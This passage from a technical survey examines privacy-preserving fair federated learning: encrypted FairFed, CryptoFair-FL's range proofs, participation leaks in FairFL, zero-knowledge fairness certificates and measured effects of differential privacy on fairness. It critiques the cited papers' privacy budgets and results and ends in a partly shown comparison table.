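The stated budgets are too low for all these experiments. To reduce the effect of the random split, Xue and Yu trained two classifiers, swapping the roles of the two halves, and averaged them. Every record then contributed to both the estimates and the choice of τ, which doubles ε by simple composition. The budget also doesn't cover their use of the exact group shares or their choice of smoothing width by cross-validation on the private data.

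## Encrypted aggregation and verification of fairness scores

FairFed requires a fairness score from every client in every round, and the original version lets the server read these scores. Bendoukha and colleagues showed that a fairness score can help a membership inference attack, and they designed a version in which the server computes the weighted average without decrypting any client's score or model. This protects clients from a curious server but makes dishonest clients harder to detect.

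### FairFed on encrypted values

The protocol uses CKKS, a homomorphic encryption scheme for approximate arithmetic on lists of real numbers. CKKS can add and multiply encrypted numbers but cannot divide them. FairFed's exponential penalty, exp(−β|Fₖ − F|), also contains an exponential and an absolute value, which are expensive to approximate with additions and multiplications. Bendoukha and colleagues replace it with 1 − β(Fₖ − F)², where squaring makes the absolute value unnecessary. Training then works as follows:

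1. Before the first round, the clients jointly create a public key for encryption and give each client one share of the secret key. Decryption requires at least t clients, where t is one more than the largest number expected to collude.
2. In each round, every client trains the model, then encrypts the result and its local fairness score and sends both to the server.
3. The server calculates each client's encrypted weight, multiplies the client's encrypted model by it and adds up the results. It also adds up the weights.
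4. At least t clients combine partial decryptions to recover the two sums.
5. Each client divides the first sum by the second, which gives the new global model.

In the earlier example with three banks, the local scores were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20 away from the global score. With β = 1, the usual weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.495, 0.273 and 0.192. If the banks' values for a parameter are 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5, the clients decrypt the weighted sum, 1.329, and the sum of the weights, 0.960, then divide the first by the second to get 1.384.

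The quadratic penalty is much milder than the exponential one at the distances that usually occur:

| Distance from the global score | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential factor | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Quadratic factor | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.19 |

Bank 2's final weight falls from 0.300 to 0.284, compared with 0.265 under the exponential rule. A larger β does not solve this, because matching the exponential factor at a distance of 0.10 takes a β of about 9.5, which makes the weights negative at distances above 0.32.

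### Why masks cannot carry hidden weights

Random masks no longer cancel if the server multiplies the clients' messages by different weights. Suppose two clients add 50 and −50 to their values, and the server multiplies the first message by 0.6 and the second by 0.4. The masks then add 30 − 20 = 10 to the total. A server that knew the masks could subtract the 10, but it could also read both values. The server therefore cannot apply weights to masked messages, even if it knows the weights.

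Clients can apply the weights themselves before masking, so the main advantage of the encrypted version is that the server never sees the global model. The same keys also work for the whole of training, while masks have to be new each time.

### What the server and clients still learn

To calculate the weights, the server needs the global fairness score F. The published steps omit how the server gets F, but F is treated as an unencrypted number in the analysis of the encryption error. If so, the server learns the exact global score in every round, the same kind of information that Bendoukha and colleagues used in their attack. The attack also requires access to the model, which the server lacks unless a client shares it or someone releases it. Clients could keep the global score from the server by encrypting their contributions to it. The server would add these up and subtract the encrypted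 total from each encrypted local score.

The clients learn the sum of the weights. In the example, they can calculate from the sum, 0.960, that the weighted average of the squared distances is 0.04. In a large federation, they can infer little about any one client from this average, but with two clients, each could work out the other's distance from the global score.

Any t clients who obtain another client's encrypted update can decrypt it together. A larger t therefore offers more protection, but it requires more clients to be online in every round and slows down the setup. With 100 clients and encryption polynomials of degree 2¹³, creating the keys took 9 seconds for t = 5, 41 seconds for t = 25 and 146 seconds for t = 80.

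### Accuracy and fairness

Bendoukha and colleagues trained on Adult, COMPAS and FairFace, a set of face photographs balanced by race, with ten clients for 300 rounds. The sensitive attribute was race for Adult and FairFace and sex for COMPAS. The table shows the range of results over five ways of dividing the data, from very uneven to nearly even, and gives gaps as absolute values.

| | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Demographic parity gap |
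|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.794–0.806 | 0.005–0.049 | 0.010–0.126 |
| COMPAS | 0.648–0.661 | 0.035–0.070 | 0.109–0.168 |
| FairFace | 0.925–0.941 | 0.010–0.020 | 0.007–0.014 |

The equal opportunity gaps are small, but it is unclear how much the encrypted weights contributed. All clients also debiased their own data, and the quadratic rule changes the weights very little. A run with local debiasing and ordinary averaging would have separated the two effects. On FairFace, a model trained on the pooled data had gaps of only 0.031 and 0.020, so there was little to correct.

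Bendoukha and colleagues compare these results with FairFed's published ones and attribute the slightly lower accuracy to encryption error. This explanation is unlikely, because they chose the encryption settings for these runs to minimize that error.

Another experiment, without encryption, compared approximations of the exponential on the Adult dataset. The equal opportunity gap was 0.147 with a second-order Taylor polynomial and 0.010 with the quadratic rule. The Taylor polynomial is most accurate near zero, although the paper attributes its larger gap to inaccuracy there. At a distance of 0.10, the polynomial gives 0.905, almost exactly the exponential value, while the quadratic rule gives 0.99.

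The tables for these two experiments also share numbers that should differ. One table compares divisions of the data under encryption, and the other compares approximations without encryption. Yet all five precision and all five recall values for Adult are the same in both tables, and some of the fairness gaps also match. At least one of the tables must contain copied values, so the Adult results are weak evidence.

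### Running time

The reported encryption overhead is about 5 per cent for Adult and COMPAS and 2 per cent for FairFace. In the detailed timings for 100 clients with t = 25, each round includes 53 seconds of local training, 1.2 seconds for calculating the weights, 1.8 seconds for aggregation and 1.7 seconds for joint decryption. The published total of 5.3 per cent leaves out decryption. Including decryption and the 19-second setup raises the overhead to about 9 per cent.

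That timing used polynomials of degree 2¹², while the accuracy experiments used 2¹³. In a separate test with 100 clients, aggregation took 5 seconds at the smaller size and 10 at the larger. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of clients, reaching 47 seconds for 500 clients at the larger size. These times are modest compared with 53 seconds of training, but encryption would take most of the time for a simple model that trains in one second.

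Joint decryption also requires clients to exchange data. The paper's table lists up to 93 gigabytes for one encrypted block with 20 clients decrypting, but its formula gives 93 megabytes. The FairFace model has about two million parameters and fills about 120 blocks, so by the formula 20 clients would exchange around 11 gigabytes per round.

### Can encryption error provide differential privacy?

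CKKS adds small random errors for security, and some error remains after decryption. Bendoukha and colleagues argue that this makes the aggregation "differentially-private by design", with no need for additional noise. They show that the error is approximately Gaussian, estimate its variance and convert it to a privacy budget, ε. Their estimates range from about 6 to over 100, depending on the encryption settings and the number of clients.

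Each estimate covers a single aggregation, but clients see a new global model in each of 300 rounds. The lowest estimate for Adult is ε = 5.9, which adds up to 1,770 over 300 rounds by simple composition. A tighter calculation from the reported noise still gives more than 100. The conversion formula is also proved only for ε below 1. For one entry with ε = 36, an exact calculation from the same noise and sensitivity gives at least 60.

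The accuracy and privacy results come from different settings. CKKS multiplies numbers by a scaling factor Δ before rounding them, so a larger Δ means less error and less privacy. The accuracy experiments used Δ = 2⁶⁵, while the privacy estimates used 2⁴⁰ or 2⁵⁰. If the error shrinks in proportion to Δ, it is about 34 million times smaller at 2⁶⁵ than at 2⁴⁰, which leaves almost no privacy protection. For the lowest Adult estimate, the noise in each parameter has a standard deviation of 0.65. The parameters start between −1 and 1, so noise this large would probably damage the model considerably, and the paper reports no accuracy for that setting.

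The reported variances are doubtful. With ten clients and Δ = 2⁴⁰, the variance is 0.003 in one row and 0.35 in another. The rows otherwise differ only in δ, which enters the privacy calculation but cannot affect the encryption error. One row for 100 clients lists ε = 40, although the paper's formula gives an ε of about 3 for that row's variance.

The privacy calculation also needs a limit on how far one record can move the result. Bendoukha and colleagues clip each record's gradient to length C and use C as the limit for the whole aggregation. But each client takes many training steps before it sends anything, and a changed record alters the model at the first step, so every later gradient may differ too, including those of other records. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, each run can move the model by up to 10C, so two runs can end up to 20C apart. With ten equally weighted clients,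 the average can change by up to 2C. Actual differences are usually much smaller, but differential privacy requires a limit that always holds. DP-SGD avoids this problem by adding noise at every step.

A changed record can also alter the client's fairness score and the global score, and therefore every client's weight. The calculation leaves out this effect.

The error also depends on the data. In the paper's formula, the error's variance includes the size of the client's model and the distance between its fairness score and the global score, whereas the standard Gaussian mechanism assumes noise of a fixed size. Bendoukha and colleagues follow the method in *Differential Privacy for Free?* by Ogilvie (2023), who identifies this dependence as a critical barrier to privacy and derives new results to deal with it. For ridge regression, a simple linear method, Ogilvie reached ε of about 2 after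 50 iterations. Encryption error can therefore provide some privacy, but Ogilvie's analysis does not automatically apply to neural networks trained with fairness weights.

Relying on the error also puts the encryption at risk. Cryptographers have known since 2021 that the error in decrypted CKKS results can reveal information about the secret key to someone who has the encrypted inputs. The usual remedy is to add more noise after decryption, but the published protocol does not include this step.

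As published, encrypted FairFed hides clients' models and local scores from a server that follows the protocol, but its global models have no valid differential privacy guarantee. Clients could obtain one by running DP-SGD before they encrypt their models and by adding noise to their fairness scores. This would take little extra computing time, though the noise would reduce accuracy.

### Clients that lie

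Bendoukha and colleagues assume that all clients follow the protocol. A dishonest client could encrypt a false fairness score, or a model with every parameter multiplied by 100, and the server could not see either. In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees*, Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) propose CryptoFair-FL, which is meant to detect false statistics. It measures the fairness gap as follows:

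1. Each client counts the model's positive and negative predictions for each group and adds Laplace noise to the four counts.
2. It encrypts the noisy counts with Paillier, a scheme that supports addition, and sends them to the server.
3. The server adds up the encrypted counts, and a minimum number of clients jointly decrypt the totals.
4. The parties calculate each group's positive rate and the demographic parity gap.

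To make cheating detectable, each client also publishes a commitment to its counts and a range proof. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it, so the client cannot change the number later. A range proof shows that the number lies between zero and an upper limit, here the client's total number of records.

Range proofs are a kind of zero-knowledge proof. According to *VFEFL* (2025), a scheme for federated learning with malicious clients, a zero-knowledge proof must let an honest prover convince the verifier of a true statement, leave only a negligible chance that a false statement is accepted, and reveal nothing to the verifier about the secret behind the statement.

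### A possible count may still be false

A range proof shows that a count lies within an allowed range, but not that it is accurate. In the earlier two-bank example, the model accepted 42 of 100 people in group A and 18 of 100 in group B, a gap of 0.24. It accepted 8 of the 80 group B members at Bank 2. If Bank 2 claimed 32 acceptances and 48 rejections instead, group B's overall rate would rise to 0.42 and the gap would disappear. The range proofs would still be valid because the false counts lie between 0 and 100.

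The published checks are weaker still, because they do not connect the proof to the encrypted value. The client commits to its exact count but encrypts a noisy one, and no step verifies that the two differ only by properly drawn noise. Bank 2 could commit to its true count of 8, pass the check and then encrypt 32 or a negative number. To prevent this, the client would have to prove that its encrypted value equals the committed count plus a committed amount of noise, and that it drew the noise correctly, since a client that could choose its noise could shift the result.

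Ali and colleagues claim security against malicious clients if these make up less than a third of the federation, but their stated limitations include arbitrary adversarial behaviour as an open problem. The published protocol can reject an impossible count in a commitment, but it cannot establish that the measured gap is correct.

### CryptoFair-FL's results and privacy budget

The main experiment used MIMIC-IV, a collection of intensive care records, divided among 30 simulated hospitals. The model predicted whether patients would die within 48 hours, and the groups were white and non-white patients.

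| | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 0.231 | 0.187 | 0.823 |
| Fairness constraints at each hospital | 0.142 | 0.118 | 0.807 |
| CryptoFair-FL | 0.031 | 0.034 | 0.811 |
| Fair training on pooled data | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.819 |

The fall in the gap from 0.231 to 0.031 must have come from training, since measuring a gap does not reduce it. The paper adds a fairness penalty to the training objective and mentions "fairness feedback" to the clients, but it does not specify how the measured gap changes their training, so the result cannot be reproduced from the description. The result also provides no evidence about the proofs, and the experiments do not include clients that submit false counts.

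Ali and colleagues report that checking fairness took 44 seconds per round with 30 clients and 187 seconds with 100. With 100 clients, they found this was 488 times as fast as a simple encrypted method that compares every pair of clients. But adding up 100 encrypted values takes only 99 additions, so the speed-up is less impressive than it looks.

The stated budget of ε = 0.5 covers only the fairness counts, since the protocol adds no noise to the model updates. The formula for ε divides by the number of clients, n, on the grounds that their noise combines. But the standard deviation of the combined noise grows with √n, so 100 clients provide at most 10 times the protection of one client's noise, not the 100 times that the formula assumes. A conservative constant elsewhere in the formula partly offsets this error. If enough clients collude to decrypt a single hospital's counts, only that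 hospital's own noise protects its patients.

Noise hardly affects the measured gap in a dataset with over 500,000 admissions, but it would matter in a small federation. If the 1,000 applicants from the earlier example were spread over 30 clients, each adding noise for ε = 0.5 in a single round, the error in the measured gap would have a standard deviation of about 0.034. That is larger than the final gap of 0.031 in the experiment.

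Ali and colleagues also tested attacks that infer a sensitive attribute. An attack based on the fairness scores was right 81 per cent of the time without the defence and 49 per cent with it, about the same as guessing. The paper's abstract gives a success rate below 0.05, which contradicts these results.

### FairFL: participation as a leak

If a client's visible behaviour depends on its counts, that behaviour can reveal information about them even when the counts themselves are hidden. In FairFL, which Zhang, Kou and Wang proposed in 2020, clients decide in each round whether to take part. According to Chen and colleagues, a secure aggregation protocol based on polynomial interpolation lets the server calculate the model's overall bias without seeing local data.

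In the usual form of this technique, each client hides its value as the constant term of a random polynomial. Suppose two clients hold 12 and 7 and choose 12 + 5x and 7 + 3x. The sum of the polynomials is 27 at x = 1 and 35 at x = 2. The straight line through these points gives the total, 19, at x = 0. If the arithmetic is done modulo a large number, one point on a client's line reveals nothing about that client's value.

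Accounts of FairFL differ on its fairness criterion. *Training Fair Models in Federated Learning without Data Privacy Infringement* (2021) describes it as reducing the difference in F1 scores between two groups, while Bendoukha and colleagues list differences in true positive and true negative rates.

Bendoukha and colleagues object that a client's decision to take part reveals information, because it depends on how unfair the model currently is and whether the client's data would make it fairer. If the model is known to reject too many qualified women, a client that joins probably has data on qualified women. If the client is a phone, joining could reveal its owner's sex, however secure the aggregation is. Clients could hide their decisions by always sending a message and encrypting zeros when they do not contribute, but this would increase communication and remove any savings from having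 fewer participants.

### Proofs of fairness for models

Work on zero-knowledge proofs of fairness is more developed for a single company's model. *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) describes how a company can prove to customers and an auditor that its model is fair while keeping the model secret. The proof covers fairness on a validation dataset and on customers' actual queries. It also checks, with high probability, that the company used the same model to answer those queries. A company with an unfair model has only a tiny chance of passing, even if it departs from the protocol. The method assumes that neither the company nor the auditor can create fake customers, because their queries could distort the measured fairness gap.

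*FairZK* (2025) calculates a limit on a model's unfairness from its parameters and some aggregated information about the inputs, then proves that the calculation is correct. This avoids the slow step of running the model on a dataset inside the proof. The process took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. The limit is not tied to a specific dataset, but it is an upper bound, so a model can be fairer than the limit suggests.

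Neither method covers federated training. A federation could use them to certify its finished model, but someone would have to supply the validation data or the aggregated information. If the clients supply it, the proof's reliability depends on whether they report accurately.

Researchers have applied zero-knowledge proofs to federated learning for other purposes. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), clients prove the performance of their local models to the server, which then selects the best ones. Clients could prove their group counts in a similar way. Each client would commit to its dataset before training, then prove that its counts come from running the current model on that dataset. This would prevent Bank 2 from reporting its 8 acceptances as 32.

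Such a proof would still be valid if the data were invented. Bank 2 could commit to a dataset with fictitious applicants or altered group labels and correctly calculate its counts from that dataset. Preventing this requires evidence from outside the protocol, such as records signed by an independent registry or an auditor's inspection of a sample at the bank. Hospitals and banks already undergo such inspections, but nobody could inspect the records on millions of phones.

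## Measured effects of privacy protection on fairness and accuracy

The clipping and noise used in differential privacy make training less precise and the model less accurate, and the loss of accuracy can be mainly in small groups. Encryption should not change what the model learns. Experiments show uneven losses between groups for some datasets and fairness measures but not others, and many are too imprecise to detect small changes in fairness.

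### Why clipping and noise can hurt small groups more

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a network on MNIST after cutting the images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. With ordinary training, the network recognized 97 per cent of the 8s and 99 per cent of the 2s, which were still plentiful. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, it recognized 98 per cent of the 2s but only 77 per cent of the 8s. Gradient clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93 per cent for the 8s.

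A model makes larger errors on examples it has rarely seen, so their gradients are longer. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient had a length of about 12 for the rare digit, 8, and less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping to a length of 1 shrinks a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth and one of length 3 to a third, so the 8s lose the longer gradients that had partly made up for having few examples.

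Noise then adds to the damage. A batch of 256 images contained two or three images of the digit 8 and about 28 of the digit 2. After clipping, the gradients of the 8s could add up to a length of at most about 2.3, and those of the 2s to 28. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.8 in any one direction, which is a third of the maximum for the 8s but only 3 per cent of the maximum for the 2s. The gradients of the 8s were long enough to outweigh the noise if they were not clipped, and the clipped gradients could still add up over many steps if no noise was added.

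Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a federated language model on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, clipping each user's whole update and adding noise. Accuracy fell for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and rose for those with very small ones, because the private model mostly predicted common words. But the noise in each parameter was about a hundredth of the most one user could contribute, so the model had no meaningful privacy guarantee.

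The complexity of a group's data, as well as the group's size, can affect how much accuracy it loses. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a majority group lost more accuracy than a minority group because the majority's data were more complex and produced larger gradients.

### Results that limit or dispute the effect

Mangold, Perrot and colleagues (2022), in *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification*, proved a limit on how much privacy can change a model's fairness. A small change to the parameters affects decisions only for people near the decision boundary. If the private model is close to the ordinary one and few people are near the boundary, the two models must have similar fairness gaps. For demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, the difference is at most of order

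√p / (nε),

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of training records. At ε = 1, the limit for demographic parity was 0.0975 on CelebA, with 182,339 training records, and 0.0026 on US census data with about 1.5 million.

These limits are useful only for large datasets. The CelebA limit scaled to 10,000 records is about 1.8, which rules out nothing because no gap can exceed 1. The proof assumes a training objective with a single, well-defined optimum, as in regularized logistic regression, so it does not cover neural networks. It also assumes central training. If 50 equally large clients each added noise to their own model before averaging, the noise in the average would be about seven times as large as in central training. The result covers only the difference between the private and ordinary models, so a private model can be very unfair if the ordinary one is.

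Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, found that privacy slightly improved fairness in most of their tests. They randomized several sensitive attributes in the training data, left the other features and the outcomes exact, and tested the models on unaltered data. Over 20 runs on the Adult dataset, the average parity gap between men and women fell from 0.37 to about 0.34 at the strongest privacy setting, while accuracy fell by about 1 per cent. One measure worsened, as the accuracy gap between people with and without disabilities grew from 0.17 to 0.30 on data about public health insurance.

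This is compatible with the results for DP-SGD, because Arcolezi and colleagues neither clipped gradients nor added noise to them. Their method is closer to removing the sensitive attribute from the model's inputs. In one version, they divided the privacy budget among four attributes in proportion to how many values each attribute can take. In the Adult dataset, sex accounts for two of the 122 values, so it gets a budget of 0.16 when the total is ε = 10. Under randomized response, the recorded sex is then correct only 54 per cent of the time. A model can learn little from such a column, but it can still learn from occupation and other features that differ between men and women, which probably explains why most of the gap remained.

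Studies also disagree about whether DP-SGD itself worsens fairness. Earlier studies often trained the private model with settings, such as the learning rate, chosen for an ordinary model. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that DP-SGD need not worsen fairness if these settings are tuned for private training. Demelius and colleagues tested this claim on six datasets with ε = 5, training the models centrally and checking differences for statistical significance. The table shows where DP-SGD made each measure significantly worse when it reused the settings that gave the ordinary model its best accuracy.

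| | Adult | Law school | COMPAS | Census employment | CelebA | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse | worse |
| Accuracy gap | worse | – | worse | – | worse | worse |
| Demographic parity gap | worse | – | – | worse | – | n/a |
| Equalized odds gap | worse | – | – | worse | worse | n/a |

DP-SGD's effect on fairness depends on how one chooses the hyperparameters. When Demelius and colleagues chose them by the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy, DP-SGD no longer widened the parity and equalized odds gaps on Adult, but it did widen them on COMPAS. Tuning the private model for accuracy removed the widening of both gaps on Adult but improved neither gap on the census or CelebA data. Tuning is therefore worthwhile, but it does not reliably protect fairness and it uses some of the privacy budget.

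### Noise compared with encryption

In *Empirical Analysis of Privacy-Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, Wasif, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation. They used MNIST, the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, 4,320 brain scans for detecting Alzheimer's disease, and 284,807 credit card transactions. They divided each dataset among 50 simulated clients, evenly in some runs and unevenly in others. Five clients took part in each of 20 rounds. The results are averages over ten runs.

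The study combined these protections with methods that aim to serve all clients equally well. q-FedAvg multiplies each client's update by that client's loss raised to the power q. Setting q = 0 gives ordinary federated averaging, and a larger q gives more weight to clients with high losses. q-MAML applies similar weights while training a model that clients can adapt quickly. Ditto trains a personal model for each client alongside the shared one, but it appears only in a separate comparison of fair training methods, without the three privacy techniques.

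Fairness here means similar performance across clients. The main measure, loss disparity, is the variance of the clients' losses, and a second is the variance of their accuracies. The experiments use no sensitive attribute, and the preprint describes the aim as benefits for all participants "rather than just group fairness". The results therefore provide no direct evidence about demographic parity or equalized odds.

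The table shows loss disparity for q-FedAvg on unevenly divided data. The paper's main tables omit some combinations.

| | MNIST, q = 0 | MNIST, q = 1 | MNIST, q = 10 | Brain scans, q = 0 | Brain scans, q = 1 | Brain scans, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added by each client | – | – | – | 0.0009 | 0.0545 | 0.0080 |
| Noise added by the server | 0.0627 | 0.1640 | 0.0926 | – | – | – |
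| Homomorphic encryption | 0.0794 | 0.0911 | 0.0028 | 0.0020 | 0.0456 | 0.0060 |
| Secure multiparty computation | 0.0812 | 0.0909 | 0.0097 | 0.0834 | 0.0524 | 0.0104 |

Wasif and colleagues conclude that encryption and secure computation are significantly fairer than differential privacy on uneven data. Their figures support this for server noise on MNIST at q = 1 and q = 10, but not at q = 0. On the brain scans, client noise had the lowest disparity at q = 0 and was close to the other two methods at q = 1 and q = 10.

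Wasif and colleagues also conclude that a larger ε makes the model fairer, but their MNIST results show the opposite. On unevenly divided data, raising ε from 2 to 8 increased loss disparity from 0.0146 to 0.0732 for q-FedAvg and from 0.0130 to 0.0824 for q-MAML. The paper describes the q-FedAvg increase as a fall. On evenly divided Fashion-MNIST, q-FedAvg's disparity did fall, from 0.0064 to 0.0022.

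The stated privacy budgets are too low. The algorithm adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of Δ/ε, where Δ is the largest influence of one unit of data, but it has no clipping step to enforce that limit, and the noise formula contains no δ. Even if the limit holds, the noise added for a stated ε of 8 guarantees only an ε of about 65 for a single release at δ = 10⁻⁵. The measure of membership inference is also unreliable, because its formula cannot give a value above 0.5, but the tables contain values up to 0.94.

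### Why exact secure computation should change nothing

Secure computation performs the same arithmetic on numbers the server cannot read. If the starting model, the selected clients and their batches are the same, the encrypted average should match the ordinary one apart from rounding. Accuracy should then match too, as should fairness across clients or groups.

On MNIST at q = 1, disparity was almost the same with homomorphic encryption (0.0911) and secure multiparty computation (0.0909), as expected. On the brain scans at q = 0, it was 0.0020 with homomorphic encryption and more than forty times higher, 0.0834, with secure multiparty computation. This gap is too large to come from ordinary rounding.

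Random variation between runs is one possible cause. Only five of the 50 clients take part in each of the 20 rounds, so each client is selected twice on average, and the last few selected can strongly affect the final model. Wasif and colleagues say they report standard deviations, but the main tables omit them, so readers cannot tell how much the runs varied.

Errors in the tables are another possible cause. Two tables report the loss disparity for encrypted q-FedAvg on unevenly divided brain scans, apparently with the same settings, but one gives 0.0456 and the other 0.00015. A third table lists identical disparities for brain scans and card transactions at all three values of ε, although the datasets and kinds of model differ.

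Encryption can affect fairness if it forces a change in the algorithm, such as the milder penalty in Bendoukha and colleagues' version of FairFed. Slow encryption could also affect it by making clients with weak hardware drop out. To separate these effects from chance, researchers would have to run the same training with and without encryption, using the same random choices.

### Why fairness gaps move irregularly

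In studies of individual methods, such as FPFL, PUFFLE and SaFer-FL, accuracy usually falls as ε gets smaller, while the fairness gap may grow, shrink or show no trend. However, *Toward the Tradeoffs between Privacy, Fairness and Utility in Federated Learning* (2023) reports that adding privacy made a fair model more accurate but less fair. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) calls the effects highly dependent on context.

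Part of the irregularity may be real, because noise can widen a gap by mainly harming the smaller group's accuracy, or narrow it by making decisions more random for everyone. In the example of 1,000 applicants, reversing a random fifth of all decisions would reduce the parity gap from 0.175 to 0.105 and the true positive rate gap from 0.10 to 0.06, but increase errors from 210 to about 326. The balance between these effects can change with ε.

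Sampling error is another likely cause. Suppose a test set contains 30 qualified people from the smaller group and the model's true positive rate for that group is 0.80. The standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 30) = 0.073,

so the measured rate will usually lie between about 0.66 and 0.94. If the other group has 300 qualified people and the same true rate, the standard error of the gap is 0.077. A perfectly fair model would then show a gap of more than 0.05 about half of the time. To measure the gap to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence, one would need about 3,100 qualified people from each group.

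SaFer-FL's MovieLens sample contains thousands of ratings but only about 24 women. If users' own true positive rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average for 24 women has a standard error of 0.04. All of SaFer-FL's true positive rate gaps on this dataset are smaller than that, ranging from 0.001 to 0.036 at ε between 1 and 10. On Adult, the standard test set has about 590 high-income women, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 for a true positive rate of 0.5. Differences of one or two hundredths between methods are therefore weak evidence.

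The fall from 97 to 77 per cent is far too large to be sampling error, since the MNIST test set has 974 images of the digit 8. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain PUFFLE's irregular results on CelebA, which has about 200,000 photographs.

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) found that fairness scores varied strongly between training runs, and even between passes over the data within one run, while the F1 score stayed fairly stable. The study traced the variation in fairness to uncertain predictions for the minority. Differential privacy adds more randomness to training, and *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) shows that this can make a model's decision about a person depend more on the particular training run.

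Suppose two runs disagree about six of the 30 qualified people, and each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. The difference between the two measured true positive rates then has a standard deviation of √6/30, or about 0.08. Averaging more runs reduces this variation, but if every run uses the same 30 people, the error from testing so few people remains. The PrivFairFL experiments used three runs, which are too few to average out even the variation between runs. FDP-Fair's simulations used 200 repetitions and showed regular changes in error as ε varied.

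Confidence intervals would show readers how uncertain a fairness gap is. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) audited models on 20 random splits of Adult and COMPAS. For one small group, a fixed threshold indicated unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while the interval-based test found too little evidence of a violation in all of them. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) trained with five random seeds and resampled 1,000 test documents 10,000 times to estimate uncertainty. The protected ethnic group had 136 or 59 documents, depending on how the study identified it, and the study found no consistent change in fairness.

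### Old datasets and simulated clients

According to Salazar and colleagues, 33 of the 48 works in their survey used the Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 US census survey. Methods that researchers repeatedly develop and compare on one dataset may suit its peculiarities, and success on Adult is weak evidence that a method would work in present-day lending or medicine.

The federations are usually artificial too. Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025), in *Fairness in Federated Learning*, reviewed 121 papers on the subject. Most divided a central dataset into simulated clients, and fewer than 10 per cent used data specific to their intended application. Many of the papers on group fairness cited finance, justice or healthcare as motivation, but only one both started from a real federated problem and tested its method on real federated data.

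Experiments often use few clients. *FedFACT* used two for COMPAS and five for other datasets so that each client would have enough records to estimate its own fairness gap. This makes the measurements more reliable, but it avoids the difficulty that a larger federation of clients with few records would face.

Sensitive attributes also tend to have only two values. *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* (2026) tests its method on German credit records, heart disease data and COMPAS, with three clients that hold different features of the same people. It splits age at 25 and race into African American and other. Using two groups makes each group larger, which reduces sampling error, but it can hide differences among the people within a group.

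Recent benchmarks address some of these weaknesses. *When the Server Steps In* (2026) divides census data by state among 51 clients, as one of the FairFed tests did, which preserves real regional differences. Its image tests are less realistic, since they treat odd and even digits as the sensitive groups. *FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) provides federated datasets whose clients have different and sometimes conflicting biases, meant to reveal models that look fair on average but discriminate at individual clients. Ali and colleagues built a larger benchmark with a million records at 100 institutions, but the records and institutions are synthetic.

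Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *FairFedMed*, come closer to a real medical federation. One part of their benchmark treats chest X-ray collections from two institutions as two clients, with 10,000 images from each and race, age and sex as sensitive attributes. The patients and imaging practices differ between the sites, but Li and colleagues selected the images so that 40.5 per cent at each site showed disease, which removes a difference that real hospitals would often have.

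The other part contains eye scans from 16,681 patients, with six demographic attributes, several of which have more than two values. All the patients attended one hospital, and Li and colleagues divided them among three simulated sites. Small groups are still a problem. Hispanic patients make up 3.7 per cent of the data, or about 617 people, and a fifth of the data is reserved for testing. If about half of the Hispanic test patients have glaucoma, as in the whole dataset, their true positive rate is calculated from about 60 people, or roughly 20 at each site.

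## The methods side by side

Measured fairness gaps are often too uncertain to rank the methods, so choosing between them depends mainly on what each one requires and protects. The table covers thirteen methods for group fairness. An asterisk marks a guarantee that does not fully hold for the published algorithm, or whose stated privacy budget is incomplete. "Own client" means people need to trust only the institution or device that already holds their data.

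| Method | Setting | Criterion | Attribute needed for | Protection of updates | Protection of final model | Source of guarantee | Unit of privacy | Parties trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed | Cross-silo | Equal opportunity or demographic parity | Training | None | None | Secure aggregation of some fairness statistics | None | Server |
| FedFB | Cross-silo | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | Training | None | None | None (rounding only) | None | Server |
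| Abay and colleagues, global reweighting | Cross-silo | None fixed | Training | None | None | Differential privacy for counts* | One record (implied) | Server |
| FPFL | Cross-silo | Demographic parity or equalized odds | Training | DP-SGD* | DP-SGD* | Differential privacy* | One record | Own client |
| Multiplier method | Cross-device | Equal opportunity, equal accuracy and others | Training | Secure computation of the sum | Noise in the sum | Secure computation and differential privacy | All of a user's data | Whoever computes the sum and adds noise |
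| PUFFLE | Cross-device in name, but with hundreds of records per client | Demographic parity | Training | DP-SGD* | DP-SGD* | Differential privacy* | One record | Own client |
| PrivFairFL-Pre | Both | None fixed | Training | DP-SGD* | DP-SGD* | Multiparty computation and differential privacy* | One record | Computing servers, not to collude |
| PrivFairFL-Post | Both | Equal opportunity (tested) | Setting thresholds and prediction | Depends on training method | Noisy thresholds*; model depends on training method | Multiparty computation and differential privacy* | One record | Computing servers, not to collude |
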